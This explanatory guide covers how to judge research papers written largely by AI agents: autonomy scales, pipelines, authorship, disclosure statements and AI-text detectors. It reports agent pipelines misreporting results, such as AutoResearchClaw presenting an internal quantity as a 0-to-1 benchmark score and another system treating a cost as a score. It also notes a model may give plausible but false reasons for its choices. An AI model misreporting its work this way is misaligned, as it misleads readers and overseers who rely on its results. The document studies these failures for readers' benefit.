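# How to judge research papers written largely by AI agents

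## How AI agents write papers, and what readers can no longer infer from good prose

A research paper reports the question, method and results of a piece of scientific or scholarly work, and the argument that connects them. Until recently, the listed authors did the work and wrote it up, or at least supervised those who did. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do much of the research and writing. An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out its own next steps, such as searching, coding, running experiments and writing. In an agent-written paper, AI agents produced the text and usually much of the research, whoever is listed as the author. The named author, the person or organisation in the author line, may have directed every step or read little beyond the abstract.

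Agents can do serious research. In September 2026, about ten thousand of them, running at OpenAI for 88 hours, produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes the episode in detail. Agents have also produced tidy papers whose main number is meaningless, and these can look much like papers that report serious research.

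### From polishing to a full pipeline

AI involvement ranges from a researcher who does all the research and asks a model to fix the English, to one who names a field and lets agents pick the problems. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) divides this range into five levels, L0 to L4. The boundary that matters most to a reader is between L1, "Human-Led, AI-Assisted", and L2, "Human-Verified, AI-Executed". From L2 upwards, the AI does work that a person would otherwise have done directly, such as changing files, running analyses and producing intermediate results. The named author then knows the work roughly as a supervisor does, from what the AI hands back.

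Readers can learn little from a claim of "level 4 autonomy" unless the author names the scale, because the same number means different things on different scales. In *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), Level 4 means a person brings an idea and a plan, and the agent runs experiments for hours or days to pursue it. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Level 4 means the system forms its own questions and hypotheses within a broad domain.

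Two cases from autumn 2026 show how much human involvement can vary. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, directed an agent to analyse submissions to arXiv, the main server for preprints (papers made public before peer review) in physics and mathematics. The agent fetched the data, ran the statistics, drew the figures and wrote the first draft. The work took about 3.75 hours from first question to complete draft, with 176 tool calls by the model and some 60 interactions from Contaldi, who estimates that the same job would take a working week or more by hand. Gusev and Bernal Neira, at Purdue University, were much less involved. They gave groups of agents a scope, a collection of papers, computing tools and an instruction to keep making progress, but no scientific ideas. Within a few weeks they had material for 45 potential papers, 22 of them as complete drafts.

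Light AI assistance is now normal in the research literature. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) put model-modified text at up to 22% in computer science papers by September 2024, and up to 9% in mathematics and the Nature journals. Newer estimates are much higher, partly because the methods have improved. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, track words that models favour, including plain ones like "these". Based on the trend from 2018 to 2022, they expected "these" in 33% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, but found it in 50%. If the expected share is *p* and the observed share is *q*, the assisted share must be at least (*q* − *p*)/(1 − *p*), even if every assisted abstract contained the word. Here that is 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. Combining many such words raises this lower bound, and for full papers the estimate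 reached 89%. In passages of equal length, signs of assistance were about twice as common in Discussion sections (68%) as in Methods sections (32%).

In *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, Saad and Ting (2026) estimate the share at 54% for 2025. The estimate depends on how often the telltale words would occur today if nobody had used a model, which no one can observe, but it stayed at 36% or above under every alternative assumption they tried. Only 0.81% of the 2025 papers disclosed any use, and almost all the authors who disclosed it said they used a model for grammar, clarity or language editing. AI vocabulary in a paper is therefore poor evidence about who did the research.

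Papers that agents have researched as well as written are much harder to count. Contaldi's results provide indirect evidence of them. From December 2025, shortly after the release of models built for long autonomous work, arXiv submissions outside computer science ran 17% above their trend. In mathematics, monthly submissions rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later, and the share with a single author rose from 29% to 37%. This timing cannot identify any particular paper as an agent's, and an unrelated change in the theoretical fields could produce a similar pattern, though Contaldi knows of no such change.

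### One pipeline, step by step

ScientistOne, a system that Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *ScientistOne*, built at Google, covers the whole route from reading to write-up.

1. Literature search. The system starts from two to four seed papers and follows their references and citations two steps outwards, which yields some 2,000 to 5,000 candidates. A language model scores these for relevance and keeps about 500. Agents then read up to 100 in full and write a brief: what the field knows, which baselines to beat, which experiment to run.
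2. Hypothesis. Another component proposes approaches, scores them for novelty and feasibility, and sends the best ones down parallel branches.
3. Code and runs. In each branch an agent writes a solution, runs it, receives a score from a fixed evaluation program and revises. The best branches survive and seed new ones.
4. Analysis. The system selects the highest-scoring solution that breaks no task rule, then removes parts of it one at a time to see which of them matter.
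5. Write-up. A writing component drafts the argument with a tag on every factual claim, pointing to a line in a log, a score file or a reference. Further components check the tags, look for contradictions and rewrite what fails.

A paper's artifacts are the code, data, run logs and score files produced during the work. A claim's provenance is the recorded path from the claim back to the run, source or person that produced it. Unlike most comparable systems, ScientistOne records provenance, but its last step removes the provenance tags from the finished text. The PDF therefore looks like any other paper, and readers need the artifacts to trace a claim to its origin.

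Each stage builds on the previous stage's output. A flawed literature summary shapes the hypothesis, the hypothesis determines the experiment, and the experiment's output goes into the text. Meng and colleagues found an example when they audited 75 papers from five such systems. The task was to arrange a data table so that a language-model server could reuse text it had already processed, and the benchmark scored solutions from 0 to 1. A pipeline called AutoResearchClaw reported a score of 1,538,006.69. It had computed an internal quantity, a sum of squared lengths of reused text, and presented it as the benchmark score. The resulting paper defined an evaluation around this quantity, compared the new method with a baseline that scored 1,537,927.99, and drew conclusions that followed from the comparison. The abstract, table and discussion all agreed, though the claimed advantage of about 0.005%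 might have made a careful reader suspicious. When the auditors ran the submitted code through the official evaluator, it crashed.

Another paper in the audit, from a system called DeepScientist, described a cost as a score where higher is better. This made the baseline's 1035.1 look like the best result in the comparison when it was the worst.

Readers often look for mistakes by checking whether a paper's abstract matches its tables and its conclusion follows from its results. This works fairly well with human authors, who leave inconsistencies when they copy numbers by hand or revise one section and forget another. In an agent pipeline, one wrong value can feed every section, so the sections agree with each other and the error goes unnoticed. To catch it, readers need something from outside the text, such as knowledge of the benchmark's scale or a fresh run of the code. The section "Tracing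 the reported numbers to the work behind them" covers how often agents' numbers fail such checks.

### Good prose as a lost signal

Readers cannot rerun every study, so they rely on cues, and the quality of the writing used to be one of the better ones. Someone had to know a field and spend weeks on the text to write a fluent paper that used the field's terms correctly and met the obvious objections. Readers could take good prose as a sign of effort and competence, and guess that the authors had taken similar care with the research. That guess was never safe, but the prose was hard to fake. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, describes authorship itself as having signaled seriousness because it took effort. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that when a result took months, people could not sign more work than they understood, because they had to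 understand it to produce it.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurement of the broken link between good prose and good research in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They collected 2.1 million preprints from three servers, flagged abstracts whose word patterns suggested AI help, and scored how complex the writing was from sentence length and syllables per word. Their stand-in for quality was whether a journal or conference had published the preprint by June 2024. More complex writing went with a better chance of publication among papers without signs of AI help, but a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. The same pattern appeared in expert referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a large machine-learning conference, which makes it less likely that the publication measure alone produced it.

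The study's detector worked only on abstracts and surely missed authors who edited heavily. Its data end before agents were in common use, and it does not show that AI help caused anything. *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models* (Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet, 2026) disputes another of the study's findings, that authors post more papers after adopting a model. It shows that dating adoption by the first flagged abstract can produce an apparent rise where there is none. In reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses designs that avoid this problem and still finds a rise. The dispute does not affect the result on writing.

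Polished or AI-sounding prose is not a reliable sign of bad research either. Style is a weak guide to quality across many papers, and an even weaker guide to the quality of a single paper. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined submissions to the journal *Organization Science*. Editors invited revisions for 3.2% of the papers whose abstracts a detector scored as at least 70% AI, against 11.9% of those with little or no AI text. But among papers by the same author, the effect of AI use on decisions was no longer statistically significant. One plausible explanation is that people who submitted heavily AI-written papers would have done poorly anyway. Studies also disagree about which prose does better, even when they use the same readability formula. Kusumegi and colleagues found that harder text did better among human-written papers, while at *Organization Science*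 easier text did better with editors.

Meng and colleagues had an AI reviewer score all 75 papers that agents had written from end to end, on scales from 1 to 4. Across the five systems, average scores ranged from 2.5 to 3.1 for clarity and from 1.1 to 2.3 for soundness. An AI reviewer's scores mean little as absolute grades, but readers should expect such papers to score higher for clarity than for soundness.

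### The cost of producing and the cost of checking

A fully automated system can generate a paper for as little as $15, according to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026). Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an average of about $3,800 per problem for a more ambitious Google pipeline. Their own runs cost them $800 a month in subscriptions, but would have cost more than $15,000 over four weeks at metered prices. These sums are small compared with a researcher's salary for the months such work used to take.

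Checking papers has not become easier as quickly as producing them. Gusev and Bernal Neira allow three working days to judge whether one item is correct, new and useful, and they think that is, if anything, too short. At that rate, one person would need about 160 working days, or more than seven months, to check their 45 potential papers and 8 proposed experimental programmes, which took a few weeks to produce. Ma adds that a paper is produced only once, but every reader who wants to rely on it has to rebuild its argument. The claims in an argument form a network, resting on evidence, on assumptions and on each other. Prose puts that network into a reading order and leaves many of the links unstated. An author who worked the argument out at least had the network in mind, whereas a model may have produced the text without working out any argument.

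Ma doubts that better AI will close the gap. A better generator lets one person produce many more papers, while a better checker still has to go through them one at a time, and careless or dishonest authors can keep using poor systems. Gusev and Bernal Neira are more hopeful, with some reason. Their agents first reported certified results for 269 of 289 test problems. A later audit, also by agents, found that the checking program had accepted steps it should have rejected. The agents repaired the program and withdrew the claim. They found that 188 of the old results survived, and a new run certified 203. The agents caught the error before any person had looked at the work. But a program could replay these results. An informed person still has to spend time checking claims that depend on the choice of data or on what a comparison is supposed to mean.

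### Peer review, and what a preprint lacks

In peer review, outside experts judge a paper before a journal or conference accepts it. At *Organization Science*, as Gartenberg and colleagues describe it, a managing editor first screens for plagiarism and other basic problems. A deputy editor and then a senior editor each decide whether the paper deserves reviewers' time. Reviewers write reports and recommend a decision, and the editor makes it. The process lets some flawed papers through, but several people with relevant knowledge and no stake in the result should have read any paper that was accepted.

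Servers such as arXiv screen preprints but do not referee them. That mattered less when readers could assume that authors had checked their own work, because review was meant to be a second check. Whoever downloads an agent-written preprint may be the first person to read it critically.

### Five separate questions

"Can I trust this paper?" combines several questions that need different evidence. Whether the claims are true depends on the data, code, proofs and reasoning behind them, regardless of who or what wrote the text. Whether they are new depends on other people's work, so even a flawless proof may not be new. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that "new" only means that nobody found the result in the literature they could reach. Whether the result is important depends on what a field needs and what others can build on it, and a result can easily be true and new without mattering to anyone.

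The remaining two questions concern people. Somebody has to answer for the paper, which means replying to criticism and correcting or withdrawing the paper if it is wrong. Contaldi states in the acknowledgements that the model retrieved the data, ran the analysis and wrote the first draft, while the author set the questions, reviewed the analysis and takes responsibility for the content. Readers therefore know where to send a complaint, but the statistics could still be wrong.

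Deserving credit for a paper is different from being able to answer for it. A person can answer for work done by someone else or by a machine, and a researcher may deserve credit for a paper they have never seen if the agents used their earlier idea. Gusev and Bernal Neira chose the scopes, set the rules for checking and paid for the computing. If one of their 45 potential papers contains an important theorem, they can vouch for how it was produced, but by their own account the idea was not theirs.

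## How much the stated human authorship matters

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, listing "OpenAI" as the only author of each. The papers report full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that an unreleased model produced nearly every paper from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot. How much the lack of individual authors matters depends on what named authors usually do for readers and whether readers can manage without it.

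### What a named author does for a reader

A named author vouches for things that readers cannot check. Readers of a laboratory paper cannot see whether the researchers discarded two inconvenient samples or chose the analysis before looking at the results, so they rely on the author's word. If an agent did the work and the author never opened the logs, the author knows no more about this than the readers do, and the author's word gives them no assurance. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that no amount of refereeing can replace the author's own first check.

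Authors also answer questions and correct errors. In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, a review in *Frontiers in Genetics*, Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) include in this helping others reproduce the results, sharing data and code, retracting the paper if necessary and responding to allegations of misconduct. An author who did not do the work can manage part of this, for example by passing an error report to the agent and posting a new version. It is harder to explain why the agent chose one method over another. The author can ask the agent, but a model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the choice.

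A mistake usually damages an author's reputation and occasionally loses them their job, so authors have a reason to check their work before they publish. Someone who signs an unread paper still runs this risk, but it deters them less, because a retraction matters less to a person who posts a new paper every week than to one who spent a year on the paper. Misconduct rules could strengthen the deterrent. US federal regulations allow a finding of misconduct against researchers who acted recklessly, even if they did not intend to deceive. Resnik and colleagues argue that doing research with AI without reviewing the output would count as reckless, though they concede that such a case would be unprecedented.

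Lastly, readers take a name as a sign of expertise. They expect someone with a record in the field to notice an implausible number or a weak comparison, but an expert can do so only by checking the work. In *ProofForum*, Trombetti (2026), a mathematician at Naples, describes posting several AI-generated papers with claimed solutions to problems in group theory. He says that he has not checked every detail and wants other people to find the errors. A reader who saw only a professor's name on those papers would assume he had checked them more thoroughly than he had.

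### Content and testimony

One view is that only the content of a paper matters, because an argument is valid or invalid whoever made it. Mathematics is the clearest case. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, quotes the mathematician David Hilbert, who about a century ago defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements *A*₁, …, *A*ₙ in which each *A*ᵢ is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, *A*ⱼ and "*A*ⱼ implies *A*ᵢ". Nothing in this definition depends on who wrote the proof. Rejecting a proof because a machine produced it is what logicians call the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its origin.

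Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, takes a similar view of what the results are worth. The Association for Human Mathematics had objected that mathematicians did not ask for the work OpenAI released. Aaronson says this is as if the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy had demanded to know who asked Ramanujan, a self-taught Indian mathematician, for all those identities.

On the opposite view, facts about a paper's author are part of the evidence for readers who have not checked the results themselves. A doctor who relies on a drug trial has not met the patients, and a mathematician who cites a theorem from a neighbouring field has often not worked through the proof. They accept these results because somebody competent, with no apparent reason to deceive them, reported them. Many authors also rely on their colleagues' testimony. Levy (2024), in *Responsibility is not required for authorship*,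 notes that in large medical collaborations there is often nobody who can verify that colleagues collected and analysed all the data properly.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, go further and argue that people come to believe a theorem only after they have read, criticised and generalised it and absorbed it into their own work. In their view, OpenAI posted its results without putting them through that process. But this is an argument for having readers, and a human author is only the first reader, so a proof that only its human author has read is not much better off than an AI proof that nobody has read.

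The two views apply to different readers. Readers need some reason to believe the people behind an argument only when they can't check it themselves. So the author line should carry more weight as a paper becomes harder to check.

### A theorem, a simulation and a river

The first case is a theorem with a computer-checked proof. Mathematicians or agents can write statements and proofs in the programming language Lean, and a small program inside Lean, called the kernel, checks each step. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this to cryptography, where a verifier checks a certificate from an untrusted source. Because the kernel is small and independent of whatever found the proof, a complicated and unreliable search doesn't make the check less reliable. Readers can run the kernel themselves, and a dishonest author could not change the outcome.

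Someone still has to check that the theorem as written in Lean matches the theorem in the paper. Four days after OpenAI's release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reported that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed the match. The check, explained in the section "Checking a proof", requires a specialist but not the author. For a theorem like this, the author's main remaining job is to explain the idea.

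Suppose an agent simulates how a disease spreads through a city, and the author releases the code and logs. Readers can rerun the code and compare its output with the paper. That would expose an error like AutoResearchClaw's score of 1.5 million on a scale from 0 to 1, no matter who signed the paper. An epidemiologist could also judge whether the assumed contact rates are realistic. But readers can't tell from the logs whether the agent ran forty other versions and deleted the records, so they depend on whoever controlled the agent. An author can vouch for the logs if they set up the logging so that the agent could not erase anything, but not if they just received a finished folder.

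A survey of nitrate levels at forty points along a river is much harder to check. Readers can look for impossible values or suspicious regularities in the data, but a language model can write a plausible column of numbers in seconds. Repeating the survey would cost as much as the original, and by then the river would have changed. The paper depends on somebody having taken the samples, and an author who only prompted an agent cannot vouch for that. Resnik and colleagues imagine agents that hire people for physical tasks. In that case, the reader needs the name of the person who took the samples more than the name of whoever ran the agent. Stored samples, instrument files and dated photographs help, though somebody has to vouch for them too.

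Many papers combine these cases. The statistics in the river paper may be fully reproducible while the measurements depend on one person's word, so a reader can reasonably ignore the author line when judging the statistics but insist on it when judging the measurements.

### "OpenAI" in the author line

In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow at the Université du Québec à Montréal, criticises OpenAI's release on two grounds. He finds treating a company as an author highly unusual in mathematics, and believes OpenAI deliberately kept its mathematicians anonymous to show off its product's creative powers. He is more troubled that people treated the problems as solved on the day of release, before mathematicians could verify anything. He draws on a philosophical account of proof as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic who resists until the argument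 compels agreement, as when a seminar speaker has to answer a colleague's objection to the colleague's satisfaction. Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but says that until he has studied them himself, his belief is "basically an appeal to authority".

He is right about readers who take a Lean certificate on trust, but the certificate is a better kind of authority than most because anyone can rerun the check without trusting OpenAI. His point about dialogue is harder to answer. A mathematician stuck on one step of a paper by "OpenAI" can't write to a named person who claims to understand it.

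The corporate author has a fair amount in its favor, however. The label is accurate, and readers would have been worse informed if an employee had typed one prompt and signed the resulting paper. OpenAI also disclosed that it had tried about 4,000 problems, a success rate of roughly 9%, whereas mathematicians seldom publish how many problems they failed to solve. It keeps every earlier version public, and it warned that some results without a Lean proof could have issues, which it promised to fix quickly.

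The promise was first tested almost at once. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that the company had withdrawn three papers for errors in less than 24 hours. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues had counted another 14 proofs that had needed repairs, which they consider normal in frontier mathematics. Few journals correct anything so fast, but readers can't judge from the speed what errors remain undiscovered.

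OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* introduces an independent panel, hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, to guide how the company reviews and communicates its results. The panel had asked AI companies to publish the prompts behind each result, but OpenAI did not fully do so. Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten results.

The case for trusting a corporate author is weakest on reputation, because a company loses less than a person does when a paper is wrong. If a mathematician withdrew three papers in one day, colleagues would be suspicious of the fourth, but for OpenAI, three out of 722 looks like a low error rate. Readers can take the name "OpenAI" as a place to send corrections and as some evidence of what the model can do, but not as evidence that a person has understood the proof. If a result has no Lean proof, it is worth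 finding out whether any mathematician has read it.

### Could the agent be the author?

In the winter of 2022–2023, some researchers listed ChatGPT as an author and journals rushed to write policies, as *The ethics of using artificial intelligence in scientific research* recounts. Most publishers now forbid listing it as an author, and norms such as those in *AI and authorship* hold human authors solely accountable.

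Resnik and colleagues defend the ban by arguing that authors must be able to take moral responsibility for a paper, because otherwise nobody answers for bad data. On their account, someone is morally responsible for an act only if they caused it, are a moral agent and had a duty concerning it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a gift shop caused the damage, but the parent who should have been watching is responsible. Research agents also cause things to happen, but moral agency requires understanding one's duties and being moved by them. Resnik and colleagues see too little evidence that current systems have the consciousness, self-awareness or moral emotions needed for this. They accept that the point is controversial and that future systems may differ.

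Responsibility therefore falls on the people who use agents, and Resnik and colleagues give them three duties. They must oversee the agent throughout, as they would a graduate student whose mistakes they expect to find. They must disclose prominently in the paper what the agent did, with the system's name and version. And they must account for the research after publication, including any data or references the agent made up.

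One objection is that some papers would then have no eligible author, because an agent did everything and a person only read the draft. Resnik and colleagues reply that the person should have contributed more from the start. By that standard, most of OpenAI's 722 papers have no eligible author.

Levy's better objection is that many human authors cannot take responsibility either. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors requires every author to agree to be accountable for all aspects of the work. Yet a data analyst on a large study may barely understand the hypothesis, and a doctor at one trial site may be unable to judge the rest of the project. A rule strict enough to exclude agents would also exclude many people who now count as authors. Levy sees three options. Journals could drop the requirement, in which case AI systems may already qualify. They could enforce it and give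 many current authors a lesser form of credit. Or they could ask each author to answer only for their own contribution, which agents still could not do.

Resnik and colleagues insist that somebody must be responsible when an analysis is flawed or the data cannot be reproduced. That is a good reason for every paper to have accountable people, but it does not require each author to answer for the whole paper. Levy's last option seems the most useful to readers because it would give them someone to ask about each part. An agent-written paper may have parts that nobody can answer for, and readers need to know which ones.

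### Testing whether an author understands the paper

Editors could also give authors a supervised exam on their own manuscripts, as Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) propose in *greCAPTCHA*. The author uploads the paper with a statement of what they contributed, and a language model writes the questions and grades the answers. Some questions might cover why the author made a choice that the paper does not explain, what a background concept means, or under what realistic condition the main finding would fail. Others are multiple-choice questions about details in the text.

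In a trial, 31 researchers took the test twice, once on a paper of their own and once on an unfamiliar paper they had received the day before. Each test had eight questions and a 15-minute limit. The average score was 49.7 out of 100 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones. The scores separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.90, meaning that a randomly chosen test on a researcher's own paper would score higher than a randomly chosen test on an unfamiliar one about 90% of the time. Multiple-choice questions added almost nothing to this separation because people could search the manuscript for the answers. Without those questions, the AUC rose to 0.93. One participant, who had asked an AI to walk them through the unfamiliar paper beforehand, scored 1.3 on it and 51 on their own.

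The prototype is too crude to use for decisions about authors. Even at its best setting, it would wrongly flag about one genuine author in five. Payan and colleagues think this is mainly because the grading was too rigid. Three junior researchers did worse on their own papers than on the unfamiliar ones. Three participants got questions that only a co-author could have answered, which is Levy's problem on a small scale. The test might also miss people who didn't write the paper, since one participant scored 50.6 on an unfamiliar paper in their area after five minutes' preparation, close to the 53.1 they scored on their own paper.

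The test is meant to measure what Payan and colleagues call "capacity to verify", the knowledge and reasoning an author needs to critically assess their own contribution. They say that an author who passes may never have used that capacity, and that the work may still be wrong. A knowledgeable author can also fabricate data. A pass would make an author's account of the disease simulation more credible, but it would not show that anyone had been to the river.

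The trial also left out the people editors worry about most, those who submit agent-written papers and could study them for weeks first. It compared genuine authors with people who had barely seen the paper. Studying the paper may be useful in itself, since a person who has learned it well enough to pass could probably find some of its errors.

Readers can test an author's understanding by emailing one or two questions, such as why the paper uses a particular baseline or when the method would stop working. A specific answer is mild evidence that somebody understands the paper, though the author may have pasted the question into a chatbot. If the answer is vague, or none comes, readers should check that part of the work themselves before relying on it.

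## Finding out how a paper was made: disclosures, logs and AI-text detectors

Before emailing an author, a reader can look for a disclosure statement, the passage in which authors say what they used AI for. It is usually at the end of the introduction, in the acknowledgements or in its own section. A useful statement lists the tool and its version, the steps it was used for, and how a person checked the output. Many statements leave out at least one of these.

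### Reading a disclosure statement

Proofs and Prompts, a website where mathematicians write about AI, prints disclosures at the head of its essays, so they are easy to compare. Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, report using ChatGPT "to improve the exposition of our ideas". Sadhukhan (2026), in *Let us not become strangers to Mathematics*, reports using it for help with organising the ideas, drafting and refining the text. "Drafting" could mean writing one paragraph or the whole essay. Neither disclosure gives the version of ChatGPT or describes any check of its output.

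In *On AI Disclosures* (2026), Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, discloses using GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples of computer use in mathematics, search for legal precedents, recall forgotten words and help with the bibliography, but writing all the text without it. Any AI errors are therefore most likely to be in the examples, precedents and references. Kretschmer does not say whether every source was opened.

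A vague disclosure does more harm in a research paper than in an opinion essay, where the whole argument is on the page. *The sum-product conjecture holds for fixed-field lattice product constructions* (2026) names six models and a long list of tasks, including "proposing key arguments or generating candidate proofs". It does not say which arguments, so a reader who wants to check the machine-made steps first has to treat every step as possibly machine-made. *Reflection subgroups and the Lookup Conjecture* (2026) has a shorter and more helpful disclosure. Its authors proved Theorems 1.5 and 1.7 without AI, while GPT-6 Astra supplied proofs of several results needed for Theorem 1.2. Among these is Proposition 4.1, "the main geometric input", so a sceptical reader can start there. The authors accept responsibility for the paper but do not say how they checked the model's proofs.

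Some authors do describe their checks. *FPT iff PTIME for Homomorphism Problems on Sparse-Incidence and Bounded-Independence Patterns* (2026) has a yes/no table of AI use by activity, in a format from the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing. The author answers "no" for the research question, the approach and the writing, and "yes" for developing the proofs and looking for bugs. A note explains that the author and model worked out each proof together, then the author wrote it up and the model proofread it. In the abstract of *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026), Liu admits to having reviewed the statements, the sources and the overall structure of the proof, but not yet every technical derivation line by line. That is a good reason not to build on the theorem yet, and readers would not have learned it from a general promise to take responsibility.

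Statements accepting responsibility for a paper are easy to copy. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) analysed 13,867 disclosure statements from two computer science conferences, EMNLP 2025 and ICLR 2026. One statement, which included an acceptance of responsibility, appeared word for word in 95 ICLR submissions, and shared authors did not explain the repetition. Searching the web for a sentence from a disclosure may reveal that it was copied.

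In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) recommends naming the section, theorem or lemma the AI worked on, and disclosing any money or early access from AI companies. De Bie also warns that "proofreading" can mean checking either the language or the mathematics. In *Why AI Disclosure by Authors Still Matters for Capacity, Speed, and Quality*, Leung (2026) adds that authors should say who verified the results. Mohapatra and Pruthi's template, which closely resembles one from ICLR, also asks authors to list important tasks for which they did not use AI. An explicit "no" is useful because a false denial is harder to excuse than an omission, which can be accidental.

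### Why a missing statement proves little

De Bie looked at 152 new mathematics preprints from one week in September 2026. Of these, 85 (56%) had no AI statement. The statements in the other 67 reported using AI for the mathematics in 53 papers (35% of all 152), only other uses in 8 and no use in 6. De Bie then emailed every paper's authors, and several promised to add a statement in their next revision, so at least some of the omissions were not firm refusals to disclose.

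Disclosure was much rarer in journals a year or two earlier. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76 disclosed AI writing help. By early 2025 the disclosure rate had reached 0.43%, but their estimate of AI use was about 40 times higher. This gap overstates dishonesty because the estimate includes language polishing, which some policies do not require authors to disclose.

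Authors disclose AI use more often when asked to. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found disclosures in 3.7% of engineering articles from 2025, concentrated at Elsevier, which asks for a separate declaration. ICLR encouraged authors to disclose in a separate section, and 64% of submissions had a disclosure. Many researchers are also unsure when they should disclose, including 74% of those in a survey reported in Oxford University Press' *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (2026).

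The lack of a disclosure statement can be weak evidence about how a paper was made. Suppose agents did much of the work for 20% of the papers in a field, and 5% of those papers include a statement disclosing this. If a paper has no statement, the chance that agents did much of the work falls only from 20% to about 19%.

Some authors hide how they made a paper. Kretschmer served on the programme committee of SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference that required disclosure, and judged at least 12 of the 42 papers in one pile to be low-quality and heavily reliant on AI. One team admitted in its reply to referees that it had never read its own submission. It was testing whether a generated paper could get past human referees, and planned to train its system on their feedback. Authors who broke the disclosure policy were rarely disciplined.

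Authors may also admit the least embarrassing uses of AI first. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) found that they disclosed copyediting more readily than generating text. Among the ICLR statements, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper and 16.1% mentioned code. But norms differ between fields. In De Bie's sample, 53 of the 67 papers with a statement reported using AI for the mathematics. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the research assistant*, found that about four in five disclosures in economics working papers concerned tasks such as coding, data preparation or analysis. A statement that mentions only grammar is therefore weaker evidence that AI was used for nothing else in computer science, where almost everyone mentions editing, than in a field where authors commonly report other uses.

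### What disclosure costs the author

Authors have a reason not to disclose AI use if readers will think less of them for it. *The Disclosure Tax* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2026) describes mathematicians who use AI every day and recommend it to others, but hesitate to mention it in a paper because colleagues might judge them.

Experiments give mixed results on whether this fear is justified. Mohapatra and Pruthi summarise an experiment by Akpinar and colleagues (2026) that compared research abstracts with different disclosures. Abstracts described as written by a person and edited by a model were rated highest for clarity, while those described as fully model-written were rated lowest for quality and trust. Without a disclosure, readers speculated about where the text had come from, and adding one ended the speculation and increased trust. But Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (2026),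 in *Inspectable AI for Science*, cite an earlier study by Schilke and Reimann, *The transparency dilemma*, which found that disclosure erodes trust. *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) discusses a study of non-experts and concludes that disclosing only the fact of AI use may turn readers against a paper before they can assess how the authors checked it.

Readers may compare a disclosure with what they would otherwise have assumed, which would reconcile these findings. A researcher who admits to AI editing would face little penalty if readers already suspected heavier AI use, but might face a large one if they had assumed the work was all human. If so, the penalty should shrink as AI use becomes normal, though none of these studies tested that.

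Turner (2026) argues in *I'm Skeptical of AI Disclosures* that mandatory disclosure burdens honest authors, who have to explain themselves, while dishonest ones leave the box unchecked. Reviewers then become suspicious of the honest authors and still have to check the evidence. Turner is right that a disclosure can't replace checking, but a specific one shows the reader where to start. Readers who mark a paper down for a detailed disclosure give its authors a reason to be vaguer next time.

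### How AI-text detectors work

An AI-text detector estimates from the wording whether a language model wrote a passage. Many detectors are classifiers trained on text known to be written by people, often from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and on text generated by models. The classifier learns which patterns separate the two, scores each new passage, and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces the number of human-written passages flagged by mistake but lets more AI text through.

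Other methods work only on large collections of papers. He and Bu estimated the share of AI text in the abstracts of more than 5.2 million papers, but they acknowledge that their method gives probabilities for groups and cannot judge a single manuscript.

A detector's sensitivity is the share of AI-written papers that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of human-written papers that it flags. The chance that a flagged paper is AI-written depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all papers that are AI-written. With sensitivity *s*, false-positive rate *f* and base rate *p*, that chance is *sp*/(*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

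Suppose a detector flags 95% of AI-written papers and 1% of human-written ones. If 200 of 1,000 papers are AI-written, it flags 190 of those and 8 of the 800 human-written papers, so about 96% of its flags are correct. If only 20 of the 1,000 are AI-written, it flags 19 of those and about 10 of the 980 human-written papers, so only about 66% of its flags are correct.

Published results can be worse than the textbook detector's. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) ran a detector on articles in the journal *JAMA Network Open*. Before generative AI became popular, the detector flagged between 0% and 2.2% of each month's articles, and nearly all of those flags must have been false positives. It flagged 40% of papers whose authors disclosed using a language model. This only roughly estimates sensitivity, because some of those authors may have used the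 model too lightly to reach the detector's threshold of 10% AI text. The table compares the textbook detector with one that has 40% sensitivity and a 2.2% false-positive rate, the highest of any month in that early period.

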